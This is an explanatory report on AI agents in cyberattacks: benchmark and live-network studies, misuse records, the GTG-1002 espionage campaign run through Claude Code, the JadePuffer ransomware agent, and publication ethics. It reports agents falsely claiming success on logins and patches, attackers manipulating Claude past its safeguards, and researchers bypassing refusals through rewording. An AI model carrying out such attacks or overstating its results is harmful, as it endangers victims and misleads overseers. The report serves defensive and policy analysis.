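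Safer tests may also produce lower scores. AISI had opened the internet connection so that agents could download the tools they needed, as a real attacker would. An agent in a sealed sandbox has only the tools its testers thought to include. A monitor that stops a run by mistake also turns a possible success into a failure. Scores from before and after the summer of 2026 may differ even if the model is the same. Evaluators can reduce the problem by putting the usual tools inside the sandbox and reporting how many runs the monitor stopped.

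## Do test results match what happens on real networks?

The accounting office's network may be harder to take over than a simulated one with a built-in route to the goal and no defenders. Researchers have run agents on a live network with the owner's permission, and set agents to defend software while others attack it, to learn how far test results apply to real networks. Security teams have also published records of attacks in which criminals or spies used AI.

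### Ten professionals and an AI agent on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents and ten security professionals to find vulnerabilities in the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Everyone started with a student's account. Each professional received $2,000 for about ten hours of work, and the researchers scored only the agents' first ten hours.

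The team, mostly at Stanford, built its own agent, ARTEMIS, and ran two versions. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models, with Claude Sonnet 4 doing most of the detailed work. Each finding earned points for its severity and technical difficulty.

| Participant | Findings reported | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
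| Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version beat nine of the ten professionals and cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The $18 an hour in their summary is for the GPT-5 version, which beat only five. Over the ten scored hours, each valid finding cost about $66 with the mixed-model version, $30 with the GPT-5 version and $87 with the professionals. The agents' costs don't include paying the researcher who watched them the whole time and could stop them.

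False alarms were much more common among the agents. Seven of ARTEMIS's 22 reports were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case the agent reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. Agents in the laboratory network tests made the same kind of mistake when they carried on as if a failed step had succeeded.

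Eight of the professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS had trouble with the page's graphical interface, reported some minor faults in it and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals could get into, because modern browsers couldn't open its page and the agents worked from a command line. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was noticing flaws. A benchmark that describes the flaw in advance doesn't measure that ability.

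Earlier laboratory scores were a poor guide to these results. Incalmo had succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated networks, but on the university network it stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid ordering of tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, and the team attributes the difference to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. The choice of scaffold can matter much more when the agent has 8,000 machines to choose from than it does on a short task.

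Each system had only one scored run, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The 2025 models are also far weaker than the best of 2026. The study counted flaws instead of testing whether anyone could reach a particular goal. An intruder who wants tax files needs a route to them, and nine separate flaws may not provide one.

### Tests with a defender

The university's network had real defences, but its IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked. The result is therefore closer to those from AISI's undefended ranges than one might expect from a live network.

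In an attack-and-defence competition, each side has to repair its own software and keep it running while the other side attacks. Heldt, Turk and colleagues staged something similar between AI agents in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026). The agents competed over single programs, so the study did not test whether a defender would notice an intruder moving through a network.

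The team used five pieces of software with flaws that had no public description or fix. Four contained real flaws, including some unpatched ones that the team had reported privately. The fifth was a protocol variant that the team had built. Agents could not look up the solutions and were much less likely to have seen them in training.

In the first experiment, agents had three hours to either exploit or repair a flaw. The team wrote programs that scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and a repair had to leave the software working. The table shows averages across seven combinations of model and scaffold.

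| Software | Attack score | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores for two programs and lower for three. Heldt and colleagues warn against treating the gaps as a measure of either side's advantage, because half marks for a repair and half marks for an attack aren't equivalent. The gap also varied by model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, repair scored 0.07 higher across 15 matched pairs of runs, but attack scored 0.17 higher when program A was excluded. Five programs, chosen because the team knew them well, aren't enough to show which side AI helps more.

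The team also compared attack and repair on 209 publicly known memory flaws. An attack only had to reproduce the flaw's visible effects, such as a crash, not take control of the computer. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 and 120. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair than attack, with 161 attacks and 175 repairs, though that difference could be chance. It looks more defensive than GPT-5.5 only because it succeeded at 40 fewer attacks, and it also made three fewer repairs.

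In the last experiment, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns on the same software. The attacker could read the defender's patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code.

That figure greatly exaggerates the attackers' strength, because the attacker also won if the patch broke the software, even if no exploit worked. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five of the defender-first rounds in detail, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were real break-ins. The rounds also came from continuing sessions, where one bad patch could affect several results. The better evidence comes from 524 tests of software in which the defender had stopped the original exploit. Another exploit still worked in 92 (18 per cent). Some of these tests were on unfinished repairs.

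A developer who uses an agent to write a patch should therefore attack the patched program in several ways before releasing it, because the agent's own assurance is weak evidence that the patch works. In 9 of 12 cases where an agent claimed to have completely repaired a nonpublic flaw, its patch earned less than full marks. The accounting office does not write patches, so this finding matters mostly to the maker of its document reader. The study did not test the office's own defences, such as installing updates quickly, watching for alerts and disconnecting a machine.

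### What attackers used Claude for

Researchers can test what an AI system can do for an attacker, and learn what attackers ask it to do from records of misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's study by ATT&CK tactic and technique.

| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
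| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The high share for attack tools fits the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, in which weaponization was the most labor-intensive stage. Attackers appear to use AI where it can save them the most work.

Test results match real use less well for lateral movement. Agents did well at it in several network tests, but only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for it. Timing may be part of the reason, because the records end in March 2026 and no model completed AISI's network attack until April. Attackers can also move between machines with ordinary tools. If Anthropic bans an account while its owner is still writing malware, Anthropic's records won't include the later stages of the attack.

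The 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues treat lateral movement as the strongest marker of a dangerous user, but their scoring gives extra weight to techniques such as lateral movement, which explains part of the gap. Use shifted towards later stages of an attack during the year. Searching for accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 per cent and automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while tool development fell by 12 per cent.

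### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In November 2025, Anthropic announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had stopped a group it calls GTG-1002, whose activity it had noticed in mid-September. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. China's Foreign Ministry has said the country does not support hacking.

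Anthropic estimates that Claude Code automated 80 to 90 per cent of the intrusion work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data. The people behind the campaign built the scaffold, connected it to ordinary security-testing tools and manipulated Claude into taking part. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. An agent could issue 90 per cent of the commands while people made the most important decisions, such as which targets to attack and what to steal.

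Guru and colleagues report that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16 for accounts in their study, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out because its agent could link the stages of an attack together, which a count of techniques doesn't measure. Similarly, Irregular found in its tests that models that had mastered single tasks still failed whole scenarios.

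The evidence for how much the agent did by itself comes from Anthropic, which had access to the group's conversations with Claude. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports doubts among outside researchers, and BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) mentions critics who called the account made up or overstated. One objection was that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help. That objection is weaker now, since ARTEMIS worked for hours on a live network with models from the same year, but this doesn't confirm that the agent in Anthropic's account did the work by itself.

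### A ransomware attack with no usable key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a ransomware attack from late June 2026. Sysdig, the security company that published the report, sells software for detecting attacks and named the attacker JadePuffer. The AI agent entered a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It searched that server for passwords, then attacked a second company server that held a database and a configuration service. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted databases and left a ransom note.

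Clark has good evidence that a language model wrote and adapted the commands. The code contained long explanations of its purpose, and the attacker issued more than 600 separate pieces of it in a short time. When a login failed, the attacker issued a correction for the specific cause within 31 seconds. The agent also reacted to text that someone had planted on the target.

That planted text, and Clark's mention of files captured in a "jail", suggest the first server was a decoy set up to record attackers, although he does not call it one. Sysdig's evidence about the second server consists of commands and other traces captured on the first. The agent's code contained a comment that the data had already been copied elsewhere, but nobody has verified any theft.

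Clark told CyberScoop in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had an administrator's password for the victim's database that it had not found during the attack. CyberScoop takes this as a sign that a person had obtained the password earlier, while Clark calls its origin unknown in his report. If a person did supply it, the agent began the most damaging part of the attack with access already arranged, much as agents do in tests on a range.

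Accounts of the case differ mainly in how they describe that person's role. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* says the attack happened without human intervention, but notes that most of what is known comes from Sysdig. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that an analyst at the security company Expel thinks a person directed the model and seemed unskilled.

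The agent botched the extortion. It displayed the encryption key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the encrypted items by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from programmers' documentation, but it also works, and Clark can't tell whether it belongs to the attacker. The attack would still have counted as a complete success in a laboratory test that ended with the encryption.

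The targets were neglected, unpatched systems of the kind RAND's researchers had warned about. An accounting office with an old server exposed to the internet should take the case seriously even if a person chose the victim, because choosing a victim takes far less skill than the rest of the attack. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the attacker came back to the same Langflow server in July with ransomware aimed at about 180 file types, including AI models. If that server is a decoy, the second attack shows that the attacker was better equipped, but not that there was a new victim.

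### Only detected attacks are on record

Suppose 1,000 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use AI, and investigators catch half of the careless ones but only one in twenty of the careful ones. The records will then contain 500 careless attackers and five careful ones, so careful attackers will make up 1 per cent of the records even though they are 9 per cent of all the attackers. Anyone who judged AI-assisted attacks by these records would think the attackers were more careless than they are.

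Better detection can also make it look as if attackers have changed. Anthropic recorded a rise in the share of riskier accounts from 33 to 56 per cent. The same rise would have appeared with no change in attackers if the company had become two and a half times as good at finding riskier accounts and no better at finding low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which favours people who used Claude heavily or explained what they were doing.

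Each observer sees only some of the attacks. Anthropic can study misuse of its own models, but not an attacker who runs a downloaded model on her own hardware. Sysdig can study attacks on the servers it monitors, whichever model the attacker uses, but it needs signs that an AI was involved, such as the long explanations in JadePuffer's code. If an attacker removed such explanations and slowed the agent down, the attack might look like a person's work, so defenders may already have recorded some AI-run attacks as human ones.

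Records of misuse also lack a success rate, which is the easiest number to get from a test. AISI knows that a model completed six out of ten attacks because AISI ran all ten. Sysdig knows of one victim, but not how many servers the same agent tried and failed to enter. Decoy servers help a little because they record failed attempts as well as successful ones. But they mostly attract attackers who scan the internet for any weak machine, and would rarely detect a group targeting one particular network.

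## What does publishing a result give attackers and defenders?

A team that has shown an agent can take over a small office network could publish anything from a single percentage to the agent itself. Most of this material could help both the firm that looks after the accounting office's computers and the intruder. Some of it is much more useful to one than to the other, so the team can decide separately whether to publish each part.

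### From a score to a trained model

The table lists seven things a team can release, roughly in order of how much work they save an attacker.

| Material | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Choosing a model | Deciding how fast to patch | Soon out of date |
| Description of failures | Improving an agent | Learning what still stops agents | Soon out of date |
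| Transcripts | Steps to copy | Checking the score, learning to spot an agent | Useful while the same attack works |
| Prompts | Ready-made expert instructions | Repeating the test | Less needed as models improve |
| Scaffold | A complete agent, once a model is added | Testing one's own network | More capable with each new model |
| Working exploit | Access to unpatched systems | Proving the flaw is real, testing the patch | Less useful as people install the patch |
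| Trained model | Skills that nobody can switch off, if the model is downloadable | The same skills, including for work that other models refuse | Permanent if downloadable |

The order isn't strict, because a transcript of a successful attack may contain a complete exploit, and an exploit for an unpatched flaw may do more immediate harm than a scaffold. Even a description of failures can help someone who can program. Singer and colleagues designed Incalmo to avoid the failures they had found in agents' logs, and it did far better than the earlier system.

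A team can't recall any of this material once people have copied it, but some of it loses its value over time. An exploit for the flaw in the bookkeeper's document reader becomes less useful as more offices install the patch. A scaffold can become more dangerous instead, and its author can't prevent that. Happe and colleagues point out that users can put a newer model into a released agent, which may then get past safeguards that stopped the old model.

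A company that keeps a model on its own servers can ban a user or withdraw the model. It can do neither once people have downloaded the model, and users can also remove the refusals from their copies. But restricting access can hurt defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face wanted to use Claude Opus to investigate, according to Happe and colleagues. Claude's safeguards blocked the work, so Hugging Face used a downloadable model.

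### Who gains from a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare how much a publication helps people who want to misuse it with how much it helps people who want to prevent misuse. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. Their analysis covers only security, so a paper that slightly helps attackers may still be worth publishing for other benefits, such as scientific progress.

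Publishing a result gives attackers little if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject another reason researchers often give for publishing, which is that another team will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every team can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

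Attackers must also be able to use what they read, which depends on their skill and on how much the publication leaves out. Defensive knowledge can help them too, since they may learn how to avoid a detection system by studying its design.

Publishing a result most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what is published. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could not afford to train one.

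AI agents probably shift this range at both ends. A beginner can give a paper to an agent that can follow it better than he can, so more people can use what researchers publish. But if the agent could have worked out the method without the paper, the paper saves him little work. A published method should therefore help attackers most when agents can follow it but can't yet invent it. Instructions for exploiting a well-known flaw in an old server add little, and a new way to escape a browser's sandbox probably adds much more.

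Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it and can turn that into a fix. They learned more from the first report that an agent had taken over a simulated company network than they will from the tenth. An effective fix also has to be possible, someone has to work on it, and it has to reach the people at risk.

### Why software flaws are a special case

People who argue for publishing AI research often cite computer security, where researchers commonly publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Two master's students who rebuilt GPT-2 and released their version used this comparison to criticise OpenAI's delay in releasing the original. Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison is a poor guide to AI in general.

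Software flaws are arguably unusually easy to defend against. The maker can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects less. Flaws in other fields can be harder to defend against. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks.

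People who misuse AI often exploit ordinary social habits, which are even harder to change than locks. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that. Software might detect the fake, but the company would have to monitor its calls and put up with false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

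Cyber agents fall between the two. If an agent breaks into the bookkeeper's computer through his document reader, the reader's maker can patch the flaw, and the usual argument for disclosure applies. If the agent gets in by writing him a convincing email, there is nothing to patch. Researchers also can't warn one maker before they release a scaffold, because it may work against thousands of products. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching students how to test systems, and consider coordinated disclosure of the agent itself practically infeasible. Researchers can still privately report each flaw the agent finds.

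The argument also depends on patches reaching people more reliably than they do. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, which covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020, reports that nearly 500 organisations took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products on their systems, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. These organisations used Kenna's vulnerability management system, so a small office without one may well be slower.

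### Attacks after exploit code becomes public

Attackers favour flaws with public exploit code. A Cyentia Institute analysis commissioned by Kenna Security found that, of almost 60,000 flaws, 6.5 per cent had public exploit code, 3.7 per cent showed signs of real attacks, and 1.3 per cent had both. Attackers therefore used about 20 per cent of the flaws with public code and 2.6 per cent of the others. Among the flaws they used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity and affected six times as many organisations.

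Some of this difference would probably exist even if published code had no effect, because researchers and attackers both prefer serious flaws in popular software. An earlier report in the series, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, gives somewhat better evidence because it looks at what happens when the code appears. The number of detected attacks rises fivefold. But exploit code often comes out at almost the same time as the flaw is announced, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 3,164 flaws with public exploit code in which the median time until the code appeared was two days.

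Announcing a flaw can have a large effect by itself. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed them. Disclosure gave the victims of these attacks their first chance of a fix, but the volume of attacks then rose by as much as 100,000 times. The rise partly reflects a very low starting point, since zero-day attacks often have few victims.

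Kenna Security also found that when exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took 63 days to fix a flaw instead of 53. Early publication evidently did not make them patch faster. The 98 days are weaker evidence that it made attackers faster, because Kenna counted from the release of the patch. If attacks always began 60 days after a flaw became public, they would begin 60 days after a patch released on the first day, but only 20 days after a patch released 40 days later. The attackers would be no faster in the second case.

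The fifteenfold difference also does not show whether published code increases the total number of attacks. Attackers with limited time may switch to flaws that have available code, which would shift risk from other people to those who use the affected software.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence of such a limit. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of mostly large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These companies then disclosed many more flaws in their products. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds relative to other large companies outside China, roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. But the number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

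This doesn't show that publishing exploits is safe. Attackers used so few of the flaws that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. The companies kept fixing reported flaws as quickly as before, but a small software maker might not manage that. If attackers are short of time, publishing a scaffold may be more dangerous than publishing an exploit, because a scaffold lets them carry out more attacks in the same time, while an exploit gives them one more flaw to choose from.

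### Giving defenders a head start

A laboratory can also release something to defenders first and to everyone else later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to estimate how long the delay should be. It covers the release of AI models rather than papers, but the trade-off is similar.

The game has three players: a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory decides how many weeks to reserve its new model for the defender. The defender tries to find flaws, then write, test and ship patches, while the attacker tries to find the same flaws and write exploits. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn what it fixes. Each week that the attacker uses a working exploit, he does damage in proportion to the share of systems without the patch. Full installation of a patch takes nine weeks. The laboratory wants to limit the defender's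 losses, but it also loses something with each week of delay.

A step that succeeds with probability *κ* each week takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. The team estimates that Mythos Preview has a 31 per cent chance of finding a flaw each week and a 26 per cent chance of writing an exploit, so an attacker using it needs about 3.2 + 3.8 = 7 weeks. A defender has more steps and needs about 10 weeks. The next table applies this calculation to a single flaw. It leaves out attackers who work from the patch and assumes that anyone without Mythos Preview uses the older Claude Opus 4.6.

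| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds both up but leaves the attacker further ahead. The defender ships first only if the attacker has to wait for the model. In the full game, giving the defender a head start lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate public release, and the best delay for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks.

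The figure of 24 weeks is much less reliable than the case for some delay. It applies to two flaws, and the best delay for one flaw is 12 weeks. The harm caused by delay is also an assumption, because there are no public data on it. The success rates are estimates that GPT-5.1 made from test results while playing five security experts. Landolt and colleagues varied the rates within the range of those estimates and found that a head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of cases. However, the five roles probably share the same mistakes because one model played them all, so the true uncertainty is larger.

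The game makes other important simplifications. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can. The attacker only wants to do damage and doesn't care what an attack costs him, so the game probably overstates the number of attacks. He also cannot get a comparable model from anyone else during the delay. In reality, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack about three months after Mythos Preview did, roughly halfway through the recommended 24-week delay, though it was still far behind in exploit writing.

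Project Glasswing gave some companies a head start of this kind, and the results fit the prediction that defenders with a better model find flaws before attackers do, though this is only a partial test. According to Mosk, companies with early access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without it. The share of their flaws that attackers used within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent before the launch.

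But the share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws, most of which nobody was attacking. The number of flaws that attackers used did not change, and neither did the number of zero-days. Mosk calls the fall suggestive and expects any drop in zero-day attacks to come later, because attackers had prepared most of the recent ones before the launch. Glasswing also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, which is the comparison in the game.

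The game has only one defender, so it can't show how a head start affects defenders who don't get one. Mosk found that independent researchers without the model moved to other software. A researcher who had worked only on the participating companies' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. An earlier trend may explain part of the fall. Still, software makers outside the project and offices that use their products may have benefited indirectly.

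### Is a scaffold worth withholding?

A team with an unpublished scaffold could give defenders a head start too. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much the scaffold adds to what attackers already have, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic expect scaffolds to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and the rest. They reason that as more people use AI for advanced techniques, those techniques become a weaker sign of who is dangerous. Their main example is the espionage group GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score of 100 because of its scaffold rather than the number of techniques it used. If Guru and colleagues are right, publishing a good scaffold gives attackers the part that most of them lack.

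Attackers may not need a special scaffold. In RAND's re-test, an ordinary coding agent solved the challenges without expert instructions, so withholding a scaffold or a clever prompt would not have protected those targets. Many attackers already use general-purpose agents; 80 per cent of the people in Guru and colleagues' study used Claude Code.

The RAND and GTG-1002 findings can both be right, because they concern different targets. RAND's targets were undefended and its challenges fairly short, while GTG-1002 attacked real organisations. The test on a university network supports this explanation, since the choice of scaffold made a much larger difference there than on Cybench's short tasks. A published scaffold probably gives an intruder little help in breaking into an old server, but it may help much more in finding a way through a large company's network.

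The GTG-1002 case is nevertheless a weak argument for withholding academic scaffolds, because the group was skilled enough to build its own. Withholding would mainly affect attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could run a scaffold against a large network but could not design one. Nobody knows how many such attackers there are. Some attackers do use public tools. Happe and colleagues cite a July 2026 report that an open-source scaffold had automated an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance, though this doesn't show that the attack would have failed without it.

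Withholding may also matter less over time. A newer model makes a published scaffold more capable, but it improves ordinary agents too. Suppose a scaffold takes control of 40 per cent of test networks and an ordinary coding agent takes control of 10 per cent. A year later, with a newer model, the figures are 90 and 85 per cent. The scaffold now takes control of more than twice as many networks, but its advantage over the ordinary agent has fallen from 30 percentage points to 5. Happe and Cito expect this sort of convergence as models improve. If it happens, delaying publication by a year would prevent most of the harm from publishing. If the gap stays at 30 points, the delay would only postpone the harm.

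Before deciding whether to release a scaffold, researchers can measure its advantage over an ordinary coding agent by running both on the same tasks with the same model and token budget. Happe and colleagues ask authors to test a scaffold with at least two models, so that readers can separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. That helps, but it doesn't show what an attacker would gain from the scaffold unless an ordinary agent is tested too. If the advantage is small, defenders also lose little when the scaffold is withheld, because the firm that looks after the accounting office's computers could test the network almost as well with an ordinary agent. Withholding the scaffold would still make the published score harder for other researchers to check.

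## What do researchers, laboratories and institutes publish and withhold?

Researchers who build AI attack agents usually protect their own laboratory from the agent, but few report taking steps to protect anyone else. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) found this in an audit of 54 papers that each introduce such an agent. Of these papers, 57 per cent mention that attackers could misuse the agent, but only 15 per cent report a concrete step against misuse. Many benchmark designers, AI companies and government institutes also withhold material that outsiders would need to check their results.

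### What 54 papers on attack agents report

Happe and Cito looked for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution is an agent that chooses and carries out attacks, with or without a person approving its commands. They found 215 candidates in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 35 of them qualified. Scopus misses many preprints, so they also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early studies in the field and found another 19 that qualified.

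They then checked each paper on eleven points taken from the Menlo Report and the rules of security conferences. Happe did the coding and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also coded the papers, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. The table shows the results for nine of the points.

| What the paper reports | Fully | Partly | Not at all | Not applicable |
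|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37% | 31% | 31% | – |
| Who is affected and who benefits | 56% | 44% | 0% | – |
| Harms weighed against benefits | 7% | 37% | 56% | – |
| Dual use | 35% | 22% | 43% | – |
| Effect of future models | 4% | 13% | 83% | – |
| Safeguards during the experiment | 33% | 57% | 9% | – |
| Ethics review | 0% | 2% | 17% | 81% |
| Private reporting of new flaws | 2% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
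| Advice for defenders | 7% | 24% | 69% | – |

Ninety-one per cent of the papers describe, at least in part, the safeguards used during the experiment, which include isolated test networks and a person who approves each command. These safeguards keep the agent from damaging other systems while the researchers are using it, but someone who downloads the agent can remove them.

The agent's code is public for 39 per cent of the papers, and another 11 per cent include the attack prompts but not the full code. Teams reported withholding the agent or restricting access to it for security reasons in only 7 per cent. The remaining 43 per cent contain no information about whether the agent is available.

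Researchers can bypass a model's safeguards, for example by wording a request so that the model does not refuse it. They did this in nine papers (17 per cent), and none of those papers mentions telling the company that makes the model. In another three, they chose a model because its safeguards were weaker. Happe and Cito want researchers to report bypasses to the company privately, as they would report a software flaw.

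Most papers justify their agent by citing the shortage of professional testers or the benefit of letting more people test their own security. Both reasons depend on the agent letting less skilled people do an expert's work, which also makes it useful to an unskilled attacker. Only 17 of the 54 papers list attackers among the people their work affects. Two mention that better models will make the agent easier to abuse.

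### How to read the 15 per cent

Eight papers make up the 15 per cent. Four withheld or restricted their agent for security reasons. The other four released code or prompts, but also reported a new flaw privately or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers, such as how to set traps that slow an agent down. General advice, such as hardening one's systems, does not count, though including it would raise the share to a third.

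Individual papers also often recognise the risk of misuse without reporting any action against it. Of the 31 that recognise dual use, seven report a concrete countermeasure and 15 don't offer even general advice. Of the 23 that don't mention dual use, one reports a concrete countermeasure. At least general advice appears in 52 per cent of the papers that recognise dual use and 9 per cent of those that don't mention it, but this doesn't show that writing about misuse leads researchers to act, since conscientious authors may do both.

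The audit covers what researchers wrote, so it can miss things they did. If a paper gives no reason for keeping its code private, the audit can't show whether the team feared misuse or had messy code. Happe and Cito also made a very generous count, in which every unreleased agent and every piece of general advice is a countermeasure, and found that 70 per cent of the papers had one. The true share of teams that tried to prevent misuse is probably well below 70 per cent, but it could be well above 15 per cent.

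The audit also does not measure whether a countermeasure works. A team gets credit for withholding an agent even if it is no better than an ordinary coding agent, in which case withholding it protects almost nobody. Happe and his colleagues wrote five of the 54 papers, and he coded those too.

The audit also leaves out benchmarks and capability evaluations, so its percentages do not apply to ExploitGym, AISI's ranges or the tests that AI companies run. It does cover Incalmo, Cochise and Fang and colleagues' GPT-4 agent.

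### What security conferences demand

Academic security researchers publish mainly at conferences, so conferences can set conditions for publication. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences. In the next table, "conditional" means that a rule applies only to some papers or is only a recommendation.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing harms and benefits | Mitigations | Discussion of misuse | Private reporting of flaws |
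|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | – | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | – | Required | – | – | – |
| ACM AsiaCCS | – | – | – | – | – |

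All six conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but authors may have little idea what the reviewers expect. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only one or two sentences to ethics. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy requires an ethics section in every paper, but authors who see no ethical issues can just write "None". Reviewers can refer doubtful papers to an ethics committee.

The 2026 rules of USENIX, an association for computing researchers, are the most demanding. Authors had to add an appendix of up to a page that:

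- identifies everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, now or later;
- lists the possible harms, including those the authors did nothing to prevent;
- describes the steps they took to reduce harm;
- explains why they went ahead with the research and, separately, why they decided to publish it.

USENIX warns authors that approval from a university ethics board isn't enough, because such boards may not understand security research. It also doesn't accept the argument that earlier papers did the same thing. It tells authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to do the research or not to publish it.

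The same conference also required authors to share the code and data behind their results when they submitted papers for 2026, or explain why they could not. One reason USENIX accepts is that attackers could use a method before defences are in place. In its call for artifacts, USENIX lists zero-day exploits as a possible exception but still expects authors to release everything else. Papers that withhold material without a satisfactory reason face rejection.

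A team with a new attack agent therefore has to address possible misuse in the ethics appendix if it releases the agent, or give a reason in the open science appendix if it withholds it. In the audit, 43 per cent of papers did not mention availability. The openness rule may do more to change this than the ethics rule, because it requires every team to state what it has released.

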